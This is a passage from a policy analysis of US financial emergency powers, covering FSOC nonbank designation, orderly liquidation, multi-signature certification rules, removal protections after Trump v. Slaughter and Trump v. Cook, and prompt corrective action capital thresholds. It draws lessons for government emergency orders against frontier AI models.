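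Before deciding, the council must consider ten listed factors, including how much the firm has borrowed, how much it relies on short-term funding, its links to other large firms and how closely another agency already regulates it. The council may also consider any other risk-related factor. Congress did not define a "threat" to financial stability.

Designating a firm requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members in office, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council. When all ten voting seats are filled, that means the Secretary and six others. Members cannot delegate the decision to their staff.

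The text of Section 113 in PolicyRisk's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* also contains an emergency waiver, which lets the council act first and hear the firm afterwards. The two timetables are:

| | Ordinary procedure | Emergency waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to the firm | Before the decision, with an explanation | As soon as practicable, at most 24 hours after the council grants the waiver |
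| Firm's deadline to request a hearing | 30 days after notice | 10 days after notice |
| Hearing | Within 30 days of the request | Within 15 days of the request |
| Final decision, with written reasons | Within 60 days of the hearing | Within 30 days of the hearing |
| Longest total | 120 days | 55 days, during which the designation can already apply |

The firm has a right to submit written material, but the council decides whether to grant a hearing in person. The council must review each designation at least once a year. If the firm no longer meets either test, the council must rescind the designation by the same two-thirds vote, with the Secretary in the majority. The firm can sue within 30 days of a final decision, but the court considers only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious, which roughly means unreasoned or unsupported by the record.

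The council can grant the waiver only if two-thirds of its members, again including the Secretary, find it "necessary or appropriate" to prevent or reduce a threat the firm poses. The waiver removes only the advance notice and hearing. The council must still apply one of the two tests and consult the firm's main regulator, if it has one.

Even so, the waiver would do little during a run. A newly designated firm has 180 days to register with the Federal Reserve, according to the U.S. Code's *Registration of nonbank financial companies supervised by the Board of Governors* section. The rules that follow include requirements for capital, borrowing limits, cash reserves and a plan for winding up the firm. The U.S. Code's *Reports by and examinations of nonbank financial companies* section also lets the Federal Reserve require reports under oath. These measures make a firm safer over months and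 years. The waiver can give the Federal Reserve authority over a firm within a day, but its examiners would still know little about the firm at the start.

Before designating a firm, the council can require it to submit reports through the Office of Financial Research, a data office in the Treasury. If the council is still unsure after considering those reports, public information and discussions with the firm's managers, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the firm solely to help decide whether to designate it.

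### Four designations, all ended

The council made its first designations three years after Dodd-Frank passed. It adopted its procedures on April 11, 2012, according to the Federal Register (2023). In March 2013, Treasury undersecretary Mary Miller still hoped for votes in "the next few months," Insurance Journal (2013) reported.

| Firm | Proposed | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
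| AIG | June 2013 | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council rescinded it |
| GE Capital | June 2013 | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council rescinded it |
| Prudential | June 2013 | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council rescinded it |
| MetLife | September 2014 | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge struck it down; the council dropped its appeal in 2018 |

AIG and GE Capital did not ask for hearings, so the formal steps took about five weeks. The insurers Prudential and MetLife contested their designations, and the same steps took three to four months. The review before the proposal took longer. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached the last stage of review, 17 months before the council designated it.

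GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, shed its designation by selling much of its business and relying less on short-term funding. Supporters of designation would want roughly this response from a dangerous firm, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to shrink its lending. AIG and Prudential lost their designations after Donald Trump became president and appointed new members to the council.

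### Guidance that changes with the administration

The two tests have stayed the same since 2010, but the council has repeatedly revised its guidance on how it will apply them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) observes that the revisions have followed changes of administration.

The 2012 guidance focused on individual firms, which raised the concern that a designated firm's rivals could sell the same products without the same costs. In 2019 the council adopted an "activities-based approach," under which it would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky practice wherever it occurred, and would designate a firm only if that failed. It also committed to comparing the costs and benefits of each designation and estimating how likely the firm was to get into trouble. According to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more*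 (2019), the council also cut the review from three stages to two and created "off ramps," chances for a firm to deal with the risks before or after designation.

In November 2023, under President Biden, the council dropped the priority for activities, the cost-benefit test and the estimate of likelihood. On March 25, 2026, in President Trump's second term, it voted unanimously to propose restoring all three, according to the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. The proposal would also have the council consider whether regulation holds back economic growth. After initially reviewing a firm, the council would tell the firm or its regulators what to fix and generally expect them to fix it within 180 days. If they failed, notice and a hearing could take another 120 days, in addition to the time needed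 for the council's own analysis.

The meaning of a "threat" has also changed. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), another law firm's analysis, compares the 2023 framework with the 2026 proposal. The framework covered events that could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The proposal, like the 2019 guidance, would require enough impairment to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy." If an insurer's collapse would freeze one important credit market for months without causing a recession, the council could probably designate the insurer under the 2023 definition but not the 2026 one.

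The result of the cost-benefit test can also depend on a probability that nobody knows well. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of a collapse that would cost the economy $500 billion, and supervision would halve that chance. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion a year. If supervision costs $1 billion a year, the firm qualifies for designation. But if analysts put the chance of collapse at 0.2 percent, the benefit falls to $500 million and the firm does not qualify.

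Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, supports the proposal. He called projecting the systemic effects of a firm's distress "an extremely difficult task" and said that designation inevitably means picking winners and losers, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The difficulty of projecting these effects is a fair reason for caution about designation, but it also counts against a cost-benefit test that depends on such projections. Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wants Congress to abolish the designation power. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade group, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and urged the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, a bill on the council's powers.

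Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other advocacy groups signed, opposes the proposal because it would make risky firms harder to designate. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) lists insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms among the firms that concern the groups. Their objection is strongest where there is little regulation. The council's recommendations to other regulators are not binding, and if an activity has no main federal or state regulator, the council can only suggest that Congress pass a law. The activities-based approach therefore works best for risks that some agency already has the power to address.

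The proposal was not yet final in late September 2026. On July 15 the council heard a summary of the public comments, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury reported that it would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance." The official account of the council's next meeting, reprinted as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists votes on a budget and minutes but none on designation. Until the council adopts the proposal, the 2023 guidance applies.

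The council has designated no firm since MetLife, so loosening the criteria did not overcome its reluctance to use this power. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) covers December 2019 to July 2024, during which looser guidance replaced the stricter version. The committee responsible for designations did not meet once in that period, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. The council explained that it had not selected any firm for designation.

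The reversals made the council harder to hold to account. The inspectors general set out to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough for responding to threats, but declined to reach a conclusion because the council was about to replace it. A firm under review also has reason to delay, since a new administration may apply a test that the firm can pass. Under a rule it adopted in 2019, the council must seek public comment before changing its main guidance. That slows a reversal but does not prevent one, and in 2023 the council put its analytical methods in a separate document that it could depart from without consulting anyone. If criteria are meant to bind officials in an emergency, Congress would have to put the essential ones in the statute.

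### Putting a failing firm into receivership

Orderly liquidation covers bank holding companies, firms that the council has designated, and other companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. The government can therefore liquidate a financial firm even if the council had not designated it and nobody had thought it dangerous.

According to the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section, the procedure begins like the systemic risk exception, with a written recommendation from two-thirds of each of the two boards. For a securities broker, the SEC votes instead of the FDIC. For an insurance company, the director of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office must approve instead of the FDIC. The recommendation must address eight matters, including the chance of a private rescue and why bankruptcy would not be appropriate.

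The Treasury Secretary must then consult the President and make seven findings:

- The firm is in default or in danger of default.
- Its failure, handled under ordinary law, would seriously damage the country's financial stability.
- No viable private alternative can prevent the default.
- The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the effect on financial stability.
- Liquidation would avoid or reduce the damage, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and the moral hazard.
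- A federal regulator has ordered the firm to convert any debt that is subject to such an order, typically into shares.
- The firm meets the legal definition of a financial company.

The systemic risk exception requires only the equivalent of the second and fifth findings. The act makes the first finding specific by defining danger of default. A firm is in danger if it will probably enter bankruptcy soon, will probably lose nearly all its capital, probably owes more than it owns, or probably cannot pay its debts as they fall due. Once the Secretary has made all seven findings, the law requires the Secretary to act.

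The FDIC then winds the firm up. Creditors and shareholders bear the losses, and the managers responsible lose their jobs. Insurance companies are an exception, because state law governs their liquidation. If the state's regulator does not go to court within 60 days, the FDIC can do so instead.

### Twenty-four hours in court

If the firm's board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. If the board refuses, the Secretary must file a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. The court notifies the firm and holds a confidential hearing where the firm may oppose the petition. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

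The Secretary must give the court all seven findings, but the court may review only the first and the last, that the firm is in danger of default and that it is a financial company. The court decides whether either finding is arbitrary and capricious. If it rejects the petition, it must explain why at once, and the Secretary may correct the petition and file it again. Under the U.S. Code, the petition is "granted by operation of law" if the court has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving it. A petition filed on a Friday evening would therefore take effect by Saturday evening, before markets opened on Monday, unless the court rejected it. The firm has 30 days to appeal, but no court may suspend the liquidation in the meantime.

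Most of the accountability comes after the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. The Secretary must send congressional leaders and two committees a written summary of the basis for the decision within 24 hours. The FDIC must report on the firm's condition and the expected costs within 60 days, publish that report and update it at least every quarter. GAO must review the decision. The receivership ends after three years, but the FDIC can extend it by up to two years, or longer to finish lawsuits.

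A judge could hardly master the accounts of a global financial firm in a day, and under the 24-hour rule a court that needs more time loses the chance to rule. The court never reviews the most disputable finding, that the firm's failure would damage the whole financial system. The defense of these limits is that a longer or more public case could cause the run that officials want to prevent. A judge can check the two reviewable findings fastest, since they depend on the firm's cash, debts and sources of revenue. This division of labor is reasonable, but it protects a solvent firm much better than a failing one whose collapse would harm nobody else.

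Appeals offer limited relief, because a court that found an error weeks later could not easily reassemble a firm that the FDIC had begun to sell. Even so, the firm gets a hearing before it loses control of its business, whereas Anthropic got no prior hearing in June 2026.

A group of states, whose pension funds invest in financial firms, made a different complaint in a lawsuit against the Treasury. Bankruptcy generally treats creditors with the same type of claim alike, and the states objected to losing that protection under Dodd-Frank, which lets the FDIC pay some of them more than others. Their *Statutory Addendum* (2014) sets the bankruptcy rules on dividing a failed firm's property alongside the liquidation provisions. The FDIC may need to pay certain suppliers in full to keep essential operations running. Dodd-Frank also entitles every creditor to at least as much as a bankruptcy liquidation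 would have paid, and the FDIC must report whom it favored, by how much and why. But that minimum can only be estimated, because the bankruptcy never happened. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the states could not sue yet, because nobody had used the liquidation power.

That lack of use is weak evidence of whether the authority would work. The largest American financial firms to fail in 2023 were insured banks, which the FDIC can take over under its older powers. Officials have never had to assemble seven findings and an eight-part recommendation over a weekend, and no judge has had to run the 24-hour hearing.

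### Watching a firm and stopping it

Designation places a firm under supervision to prepare for an emergency, while liquidation responds to one. The government can liquidate a firm it never designated, but a Secretary who has to show within a day that a firm is close to default needs good figures at once. The Federal Reserve would already have them for a firm it supervised. With no firm designated, officials would have to rely on what other regulators knew or what the failing firm told them.

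A stop order against an AI model is a response, like liquidating a firm. If officials had been examining Anthropic's models before the June 2026 order, they could have compared Fable 5 with other models first. They might have found a stronger case for the order or no case at all.

Neither financial power can be used on a company whose main business is AI, because both apply only to financial firms. The second designation test, which is based on a firm's activities, is still a better model for AI than the first, which is based on the firm's own distress. An AI developer can be solvent, profitable and well run and still have a dangerous model, so a "systemically important AI institution" would have to be designated for what it does.

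A watch also burdens firms that may never cause an emergency, which gives them a reason to fight it, as MetLife did. The FRONTIER Act would avoid that fight by covering developers based on their computing power, revenue and spending, without a separate finding about each company. Such thresholds are quick to apply but could miss a smaller developer with an unusually dangerous model. An emergency waiver like the council's could bring that developer under supervision within a day, though officials would still need a separate power to stop the model.

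## What requiring several signatures achieves

All four financial emergency powers require the Treasury Secretary's agreement, and none of them lets the Secretary act alone.

| Power | Boards that must agree | Treasury Secretary | President |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic risk exception | Two-thirds of the FDIC's board (four of five if full) and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board (five of seven if full) | Makes the finding | The Secretary must consult him |
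| Section 13(3) lending | Five of the seven governors | Must approve each program | No role |
| Designation | Two-thirds of the oversight council's voting members (seven of ten if full) | Must be part of the majority | No role |
| Orderly liquidation | Two-thirds of each of the same two boards; the SEC replaces the FDIC for brokers, and the head of the Federal Insurance Office does for insurers | Makes the findings | The Secretary must consult him |

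Congress can have several reasons for adding a signature, and different reasons call for different signers. The most obvious reason is to have someone else check the facts. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve see different parts of the danger, so each might catch the other's mistakes. The Treasury has less information of its own, as was clear in March 2023, when its staff used old public filings.

Requiring a signature can also give a veto to whoever bears the cost. The Federal Reserve sends its profits to the Treasury, so a bad Section 13(3) loan would cost the government money, and requiring the Secretary's approval protects taxpayers. The FDIC's insurance fund pays first for a systemic risk exception, but the FDIC later recovers its losses from banks, which have no vote, so it has less reason to refuse.

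Requiring several signatures also spreads political responsibility. An official who fears blame may act sooner if others have endorsed the decision, but each signer can then blame the others afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a ruling on whom the President may dismiss, quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that a divided executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." The systemic risk exception partly meets this objection, because the boards only recommend and one named person makes the finding.

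Finally, officials who need someone else's agreement usually have to write down their case, which creates a record even if the other signer checks nothing. GAO could examine the 2023 decision partly because the two boards had sent the Treasury written recommendations.

### Three signers and one briefing

Suppose three officials must decide whether an emergency is real. Each wrongly endorses a false alarm with probability 0.2 and correctly endorses a real emergency with probability 0.9. If they judge independently, all three endorse a false alarm with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, and a real emergency with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. If they all rely on the same briefing and believe it, they are right or wrong together, so requiring three signatures achieves little more than requiring one.

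| Rule | False alarms certified | Real emergencies certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One signer | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of three, independent | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three, independent | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Any of these rules, same briefing | About 20% | About 90% |

If signers judge independently, requiring two of three signatures produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed emergencies than relying on a single official. Requiring all three removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more than a quarter of the real emergencies. Which rule is better depends on how often alarms are real and how much harm each error does. If half of all alarms are real, unanimity is better only when a false alarm does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a missed emergency. If one alarm in ten is real, unanimity is better unless a missed emergency does more than about three and a half times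 as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a financial crisis can do far more harm than that, which favors a majority.

The systemic risk exception uses both rules. Each board needs only a two-thirds vote, but both boards and the Secretary must agree. If all 13 officials judged independently and were as accurate as those in the example, they would approve the exception in a real emergency about 81 percent of the time. If all 13 had to agree, they would approve it only about 25 percent of the time. The two-thirds rule prevents one or two mistaken board members from blocking a rescue, while each institution keeps its veto.

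When the signers all rely on the same briefing, the choice of rule hardly matters, because requiring unanimity blocks few real emergencies and stops few false alarms. A fourth signer who reads the same memo would add almost nothing, but giving one of the existing three a separate source of evidence could help a great deal.

Officials who are refused can return the next day with better evidence, so a strict rule often causes delay rather than the permanent block in the example. During a bank run, even a day's delay may be too long.

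### Bargaining in 2008, unanimity in 2023

The boards recommended all five rescues announced in 2008 and 2009, so neither board used its veto. But the FDIC's ability to refuse gave it bargaining power, which probably affected the terms. Sheila Bair, then the FDIC's chairman, has said that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve first wanted a much broader guarantee of bank debt in October 2008. She held out for one that covered only new debt and charged banks a fee. The Citigroup deal also capped the FDIC's losses and gave it preferred stock in return.

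The FDIC, which bore the cost, therefore influenced the price of the rescues, but it did less to keep them within the law. While protecting its fund, it also accepted the theory that the phrase "other action" let it help healthy banks, a theory GAO later questioned. Bargaining also takes time, and a signer can use its veto to get concessions unrelated to the emergency.

In March 2023, all five FDIC directors, all six Federal Reserve governors and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen backed the systemic-risk exception. If 12 independent officials each had a 90 percent chance of recognizing a real emergency, all 12 would recognize it only about 28 percent of the time. Their unanimity suggests either that this emergency was unusually clear or that they were relying on the same information.

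There is evidence for both. Runs had already reached other banks, so the danger was easier to see than in the example. But the two boards gave the same six reasons and relied on the same examiners' reports, and the FDIC's directors asked no questions. Twelve endorsements made on that basis are much weaker evidence than twelve separate judgments. The endorsements did commit three institutions, publicly and in writing, to the same account of what had happened.

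### The refusal of November 2020

The clearest refusal in the record came on November 19, 2020, when Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend five of the Federal Reserve's emergency pandemic programs beyond the end of December. He had approved the programs when they opened. The five bought corporate bonds and state and local government debt, and supported loans to consumers and midsize businesses. Mnuchin also asked the Federal Reserve to return the unused relief money that Congress had provided to cover losses. He agreed to extend four other programs for 90 days.

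Mnuchin argued that Congress had intended the programs backed by relief money to end that year, and that they had achieved their purpose. The Federal Reserve said publicly that it would have preferred to keep them all, but its chair, Jerome Powell, agreed the next day to return the money. Markets stayed calm, so the refusal did no obvious damage. But without a new panic, there was no test of whether the programs were still needed.

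The two institutions had reached different conclusions about the same economy, and the law let the more cautious one prevail. But they also disagreed about what Congress had meant and who should hold the money. Mnuchin acted about two weeks after President Donald Trump had lost the election, and some Democrats accused him of limiting the next administration's options. A veto intended to protect taxpayers can also be used to constrain a successor, and an outsider cannot easily tell which is the motive.

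The end dates gave him the opportunity. The Congressional Research Service observed that the Federal Reserve had often announced end dates for the 2008 programs and then changed them as conditions changed. When a renewal requires another institution's approval, that institution can end a program by declining to sign, without having to show that the emergency is over. This is useful for limiting powers that might otherwise continue indefinitely, but it can just as easily end a program that the country still needs.

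### Who can still say no

Signers need protection from dismissal as well as separate information. An official who expects to be fired for refusing may sign even when the evidence is poor. If the President can dismiss all the signers, they may all make this mistake for the same reason, even if their briefings differ.

The FDIC's board was designed to include some opposition. Banking Dive explains that no more than three of its five directors may belong to one party. When the board is full, the four votes needed for a systemic risk recommendation must therefore include at least one from outside the largest party. But in June 2026 the FDIC's directory listed the vice chairman's seat and one other as vacant. American Banker's *Travis Hill confirmed as FDIC chair* reports that both seats are reserved for people outside the majority party.

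The three remaining seats belong to Hill; Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks; and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Mark Paoletta became the CFPB's acting director in August (Berry, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, 2026). A Senate committee voted 13 to 11 in September to advance Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging the full Senate to support him in early December (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

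Filling that post permanently would not restore the opposition's seats. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee warned that leaving such seats empty threatens the bipartisan structure Congress chose (Sanneh, 2026, *Senate Dems press White House to fill vacancies on FDIC, NCUA*). Even with only three members, all then in acting roles, the FDIC board voted unanimously in July 2025 for sweeping proposals on bank rules (regreport.info, 2025, *Three-member ‘acting’ FDIC Board makes sweeping proposals on rules for banks*).

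The vacancies also raise a legal question, because the systemic risk exception requires a vote of two-thirds of "the members" without saying whether empty seats count. If they don't, two of the three directors can supply the FDIC's recommendation. If they do, the board needs four votes and has only three directors, so it can't make a recommendation. Congress avoided this problem in the 2010 procedure for guaranteeing bank debt by counting only members in office. Ignoring empty seats is more practical, since counting them would make the exception unusable whenever two seats were empty. But it also lets a President remove the opposition's vote by not nominating anyone to its seats.

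### Slaughter and Cook

Until June 2026, many members of independent agencies also had legal protection against dismissal. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. The commission's statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he had not accused her of any of these. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the restriction violated the Constitution, and it overruled the 1935 decision that had supported such protections.

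The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to dismiss the people exercising it so that voters can hold the President responsible. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent replied that the Constitution says nothing about removal and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice.

The ruling directly concerned only the trade commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now likely dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Court treated the powers to issue binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them as executive. The FDIC has all three powers, so a President could probably dismiss a director who opposed a certification.

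The Federal Reserve is the exception so far. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud before she took office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as Slaughter's case, the U.S. Supreme Court kept her in office while she challenges the dismissal. The five-justice majority held that governors may be removed only for cause, and only after notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. It relied on a tradition of independent central banking that began with the country's first national banks.

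The Court did not fully define "cause," but it required a substantial reason, judged partly by how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It reasoned that if any alleged misstep were enough for removal, governors would have that in mind when they voted. But the Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook are true or would justify firing her, and Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that a President could try again with a more careful case. The law firm Jones Day (2026) adds that it remains unsettled how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise under this protection.

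The systemic risk exception, orderly liquidation and Section 13(3) lending therefore still require the votes of one body whose members the President cannot freely dismiss. Designation is more exposed to presidential control, because the Federal Reserve's chair has only one of the council's ten votes.

An AI law could not easily borrow this arrangement. In a footnote, the Court declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy." Approving orders against AI models would surely be such a power. A new AI safety commission with protected members would also face a serious challenge under *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for precedents from the founding era, and it is hard to think of one for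 supervising AI.

Congress can still regulate how agencies vote. It could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service cautions that such rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting. A supermajority rule also protects the minority party only if it has members on the board and their seats count, as the FDIC's empty seats show.

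### Consulting someone or needing their consent

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act "in consultation with" the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. These two officials would be consulted but could not stop an order.

Consultation can still improve the decision. Suppose the Homeland Security Secretary gathers two independent opinions and follows the majority of the three, including his or her own. On the figures in the earlier example, the Secretary would certify 10.4 percent of false alarms and 97.2 percent of real emergencies, the same as if all three had voted. Consultation has no such benefit if the Secretary has already decided to act. Requiring the other two to agree, rather than only to advise, also restrains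 a Secretary who would ignore their advice.

Requiring several officials to agree, and not just to be consulted, may delay a decision less than expected. In 2023 two boards and the Treasury Secretary completed their formal decisions in one Sunday afternoon. Agreement takes longer when the signers disagree, which is also when a second opinion is most useful. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the law could let one official issue a very short order while the others decide whether to continue it.

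Requiring the three officials in the Kill Switch Act to agree would help catch factual errors, provided each relied on separate evidence. The Commerce Department has staff who test AI models, and the intelligence agencies may know who is trying to misuse them. The requirement might stop one official from acting on a mistake, but because all three serve at the President's pleasure, it would be much less likely to stop a President determined to punish a particular company.

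## How precisely the law should define an emergency

Officials who sign a certification attest that a legal condition, the trigger, has been met. The trigger's wording determines how much freedom they have, and the two main financial triggers leave a great deal. The Federal Reserve may lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances," and the FDIC may set aside the least-cost rule to avoid "serious adverse effects." Congress could instead list the events that count as an emergency or set a numerical threshold. It wrote numerical thresholds into banking law in 1991 to force regulators to deal with weak banks early, but those thresholds required no action against Silicon Valley Bank before it failed.

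### Why Congress left the triggers open

Crises differ, but legislators usually write emergency laws with the last one in mind. If Congress had listed the qualifying emergencies when it passed Section 13(3) in 1932, it would probably have left out the failure of an investment bank, as in 2008, and a pandemic, as in 2020.

A numerical threshold can exclude the next emergency. In 2018 Congress raised to $250 billion the asset size at which stricter federal standards automatically apply to a banking company. If it had also limited the systemic risk exception to banks of that size, officials could not have used the exception in March 2023 for Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion of assets, or Signature Bank, which had roughly half as much.

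Firms can also game a fixed threshold by staying just below it, or by changing how they count without becoming any safer. An open standard gives them no number to target, but a finding made under it is hard to prove wrong, since almost any bad week in the markets is unusual in some sense.

### Menon's proposal

Menon wants Congress to define the trigger, the permitted measures and the procedure before a crisis. He argues that vague triggers let agencies act in doubtful cases, lead them to improvise, and leave Congress and the courts with little to test a decision against. Vague triggers also make rescues unpredictable, which distorts how investors price risk.

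One of his main examples, the 79.9 percent stake in AIG that the government took in 2008, supports only part of this. The Federal Reserve Act gave no clear authority for the stake, but the dispute was about what officials could demand in return for a loan. Few people doubted that there was an emergency, so a clearer definition of an emergency would not have settled the dispute, though a clearer list of permitted loan terms might have. The FDIC's guarantee of healthy banks' debt that October raised a similar problem, because its weakest legal point was who could receive the help.

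Menon points to two older statutes to show that precision is possible. One is the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief. Before declaring a "major disaster," the President must find that a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane, earthquake or drought, has caused damage severe enough to warrant federal help. Menon calls such findings "specific or otherwise largely quantifiable."

The Stafford Act defines a "major disaster" loosely. Its list of catastrophes only gives examples, and it sets no figure for the damage, leaving the President to judge the severity. In 2020 President Trump declared major disasters in all 50 states because of COVID-19, although the list mentions no disease. The act's definition of an "emergency" is even looser. It covers any occasion when federal help is needed to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe," which is about as open as the "serious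 adverse effects" test for financial systemic risk.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a better example. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The President must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship." These terms have no numerical thresholds, but they divide a large judgment into smaller ones that people can check. If the President calls a material scarce, a critic can ask for the stock levels. The findings also apply to one particular power, so Congress could attach lighter conditions to milder powers.

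In financial law, the orderly liquidation authority already requires seven findings and defines when a firm is "in danger of default." Menon's criticism applies mainly to the two provisions he discusses, and his examples are more useful for showing how to structure a judgment than how to replace one.

He concedes that regulators would lose the flexibility to act outside the listed conditions, but says that in return there would be "no question" that their actions were lawful. That goes too far, since lawyers could still argue over whether a material was "critical." He answers the objection that Congress lacks technical knowledge by arguing that political appointees often direct the agencies' experts anyway, and that Congress can hire its own, as it did when it created the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1970s. Experts would write a better list, but they could not include dangers that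 nobody has imagined.

His case for defining the measures and the procedure is stronger, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic supports it. LawAI, a legal research group, criticized officials for relying on powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and for giving the company no due process. Five senators complained in a letter that the government's standards for judging a model's security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

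### The capital thresholds of 1991

The 1991 law that imposed the least-cost rule also set out when regulators must act against a weakening bank, under a system called prompt corrective action. The system is based on the bank's capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debts has $8 billion of capital, so it can lose $8 billion before its debts exceed its assets.

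Under the US Code (2020), the regulators set most of the capital levels, but Congress required that the level at which a bank counts as critically undercapitalized be at least 2 percent of its assets. FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) gives the current categories. The leverage ratio below is a bank's core capital divided by its total assets. The risk-based ratio uses a broader measure of capital and gives safer assets less weight. Two other risk-based ratios apply.

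| Category | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | At least 10% | At least 5% | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% | At least 4% | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers and on deposit interest rates |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | or below 4% | No dividends; a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth; approval needed for acquisitions and new branches |
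| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | or below 3% | Also limits on executives' pay, and at least one stronger measure, such as selling new shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | Also a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the regulator documents a better course and the FDIC agrees |

A regulator that decides not to close a critically undercapitalized bank must make a new decision within 90 days. If the bank's average capital is still at the critical level in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell that low, the regulator must appoint a receiver. A recovering bank can qualify for a narrow exception, but only if the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

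The capital thresholds were a response to the late closures of the 1980s. They require officials to act, whereas an emergency trigger only permits it. An official who would rather wait must record the reasons and defend them again every 90 days.

### Why Silicon Valley Bank passed

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalized by a wide margin, with a leverage ratio of about 8 percent and a risk-based ratio of about 16 percent. The $1.8 billion loss it announced on March 8, 2023, two days before it failed, was less than 1 percent of its assets and would not by itself have moved it into a lower capital category.

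The ratios did not show the problem because a bank may keep bonds that it intends to hold to maturity on its books at roughly what it paid for them, even if their market price has fallen. Silicon Valley Bank had about $91 billion of these bonds, and they would have sold for about $15 billion less. It had about $17 billion of capital and $210 billion of assets. Subtracting $15 billion from both leaves $2 billion of capital and $195 billion of assets, a ratio of about 1 percent before any tax relief. On that calculation, the bank was near or below the critical level months before the run.

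The risk-based ratio was even more misleading. It gives government-backed bonds little or no weight because their issuers are very unlikely to default. But even a bond that is certain to pay can lose value when interest rates rise, which was the danger here.

Counting the bond losses would have given a much earlier warning but would not have fully solved the problem. If depositors had left their money in place, the bank could have held the bonds until they paid in full. Its soundness therefore depended partly on how depositors would behave, which no capital ratio measures. Banks also report their capital quarterly, which is too infrequent to catch a run that took less than two days.

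The 1991 system leaves some room for judgment. If an examination finds a bank's management, earnings, liquidity or asset quality less than satisfactory and the bank does not correct the problem, its regulator can move it down one capital category. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve told the Senate that supervisors had lowered Silicon Valley Bank's management rating to "fair" in the summer of 2022. But moving the bank down a category would only have made it "adequately capitalized," which carries few restrictions.

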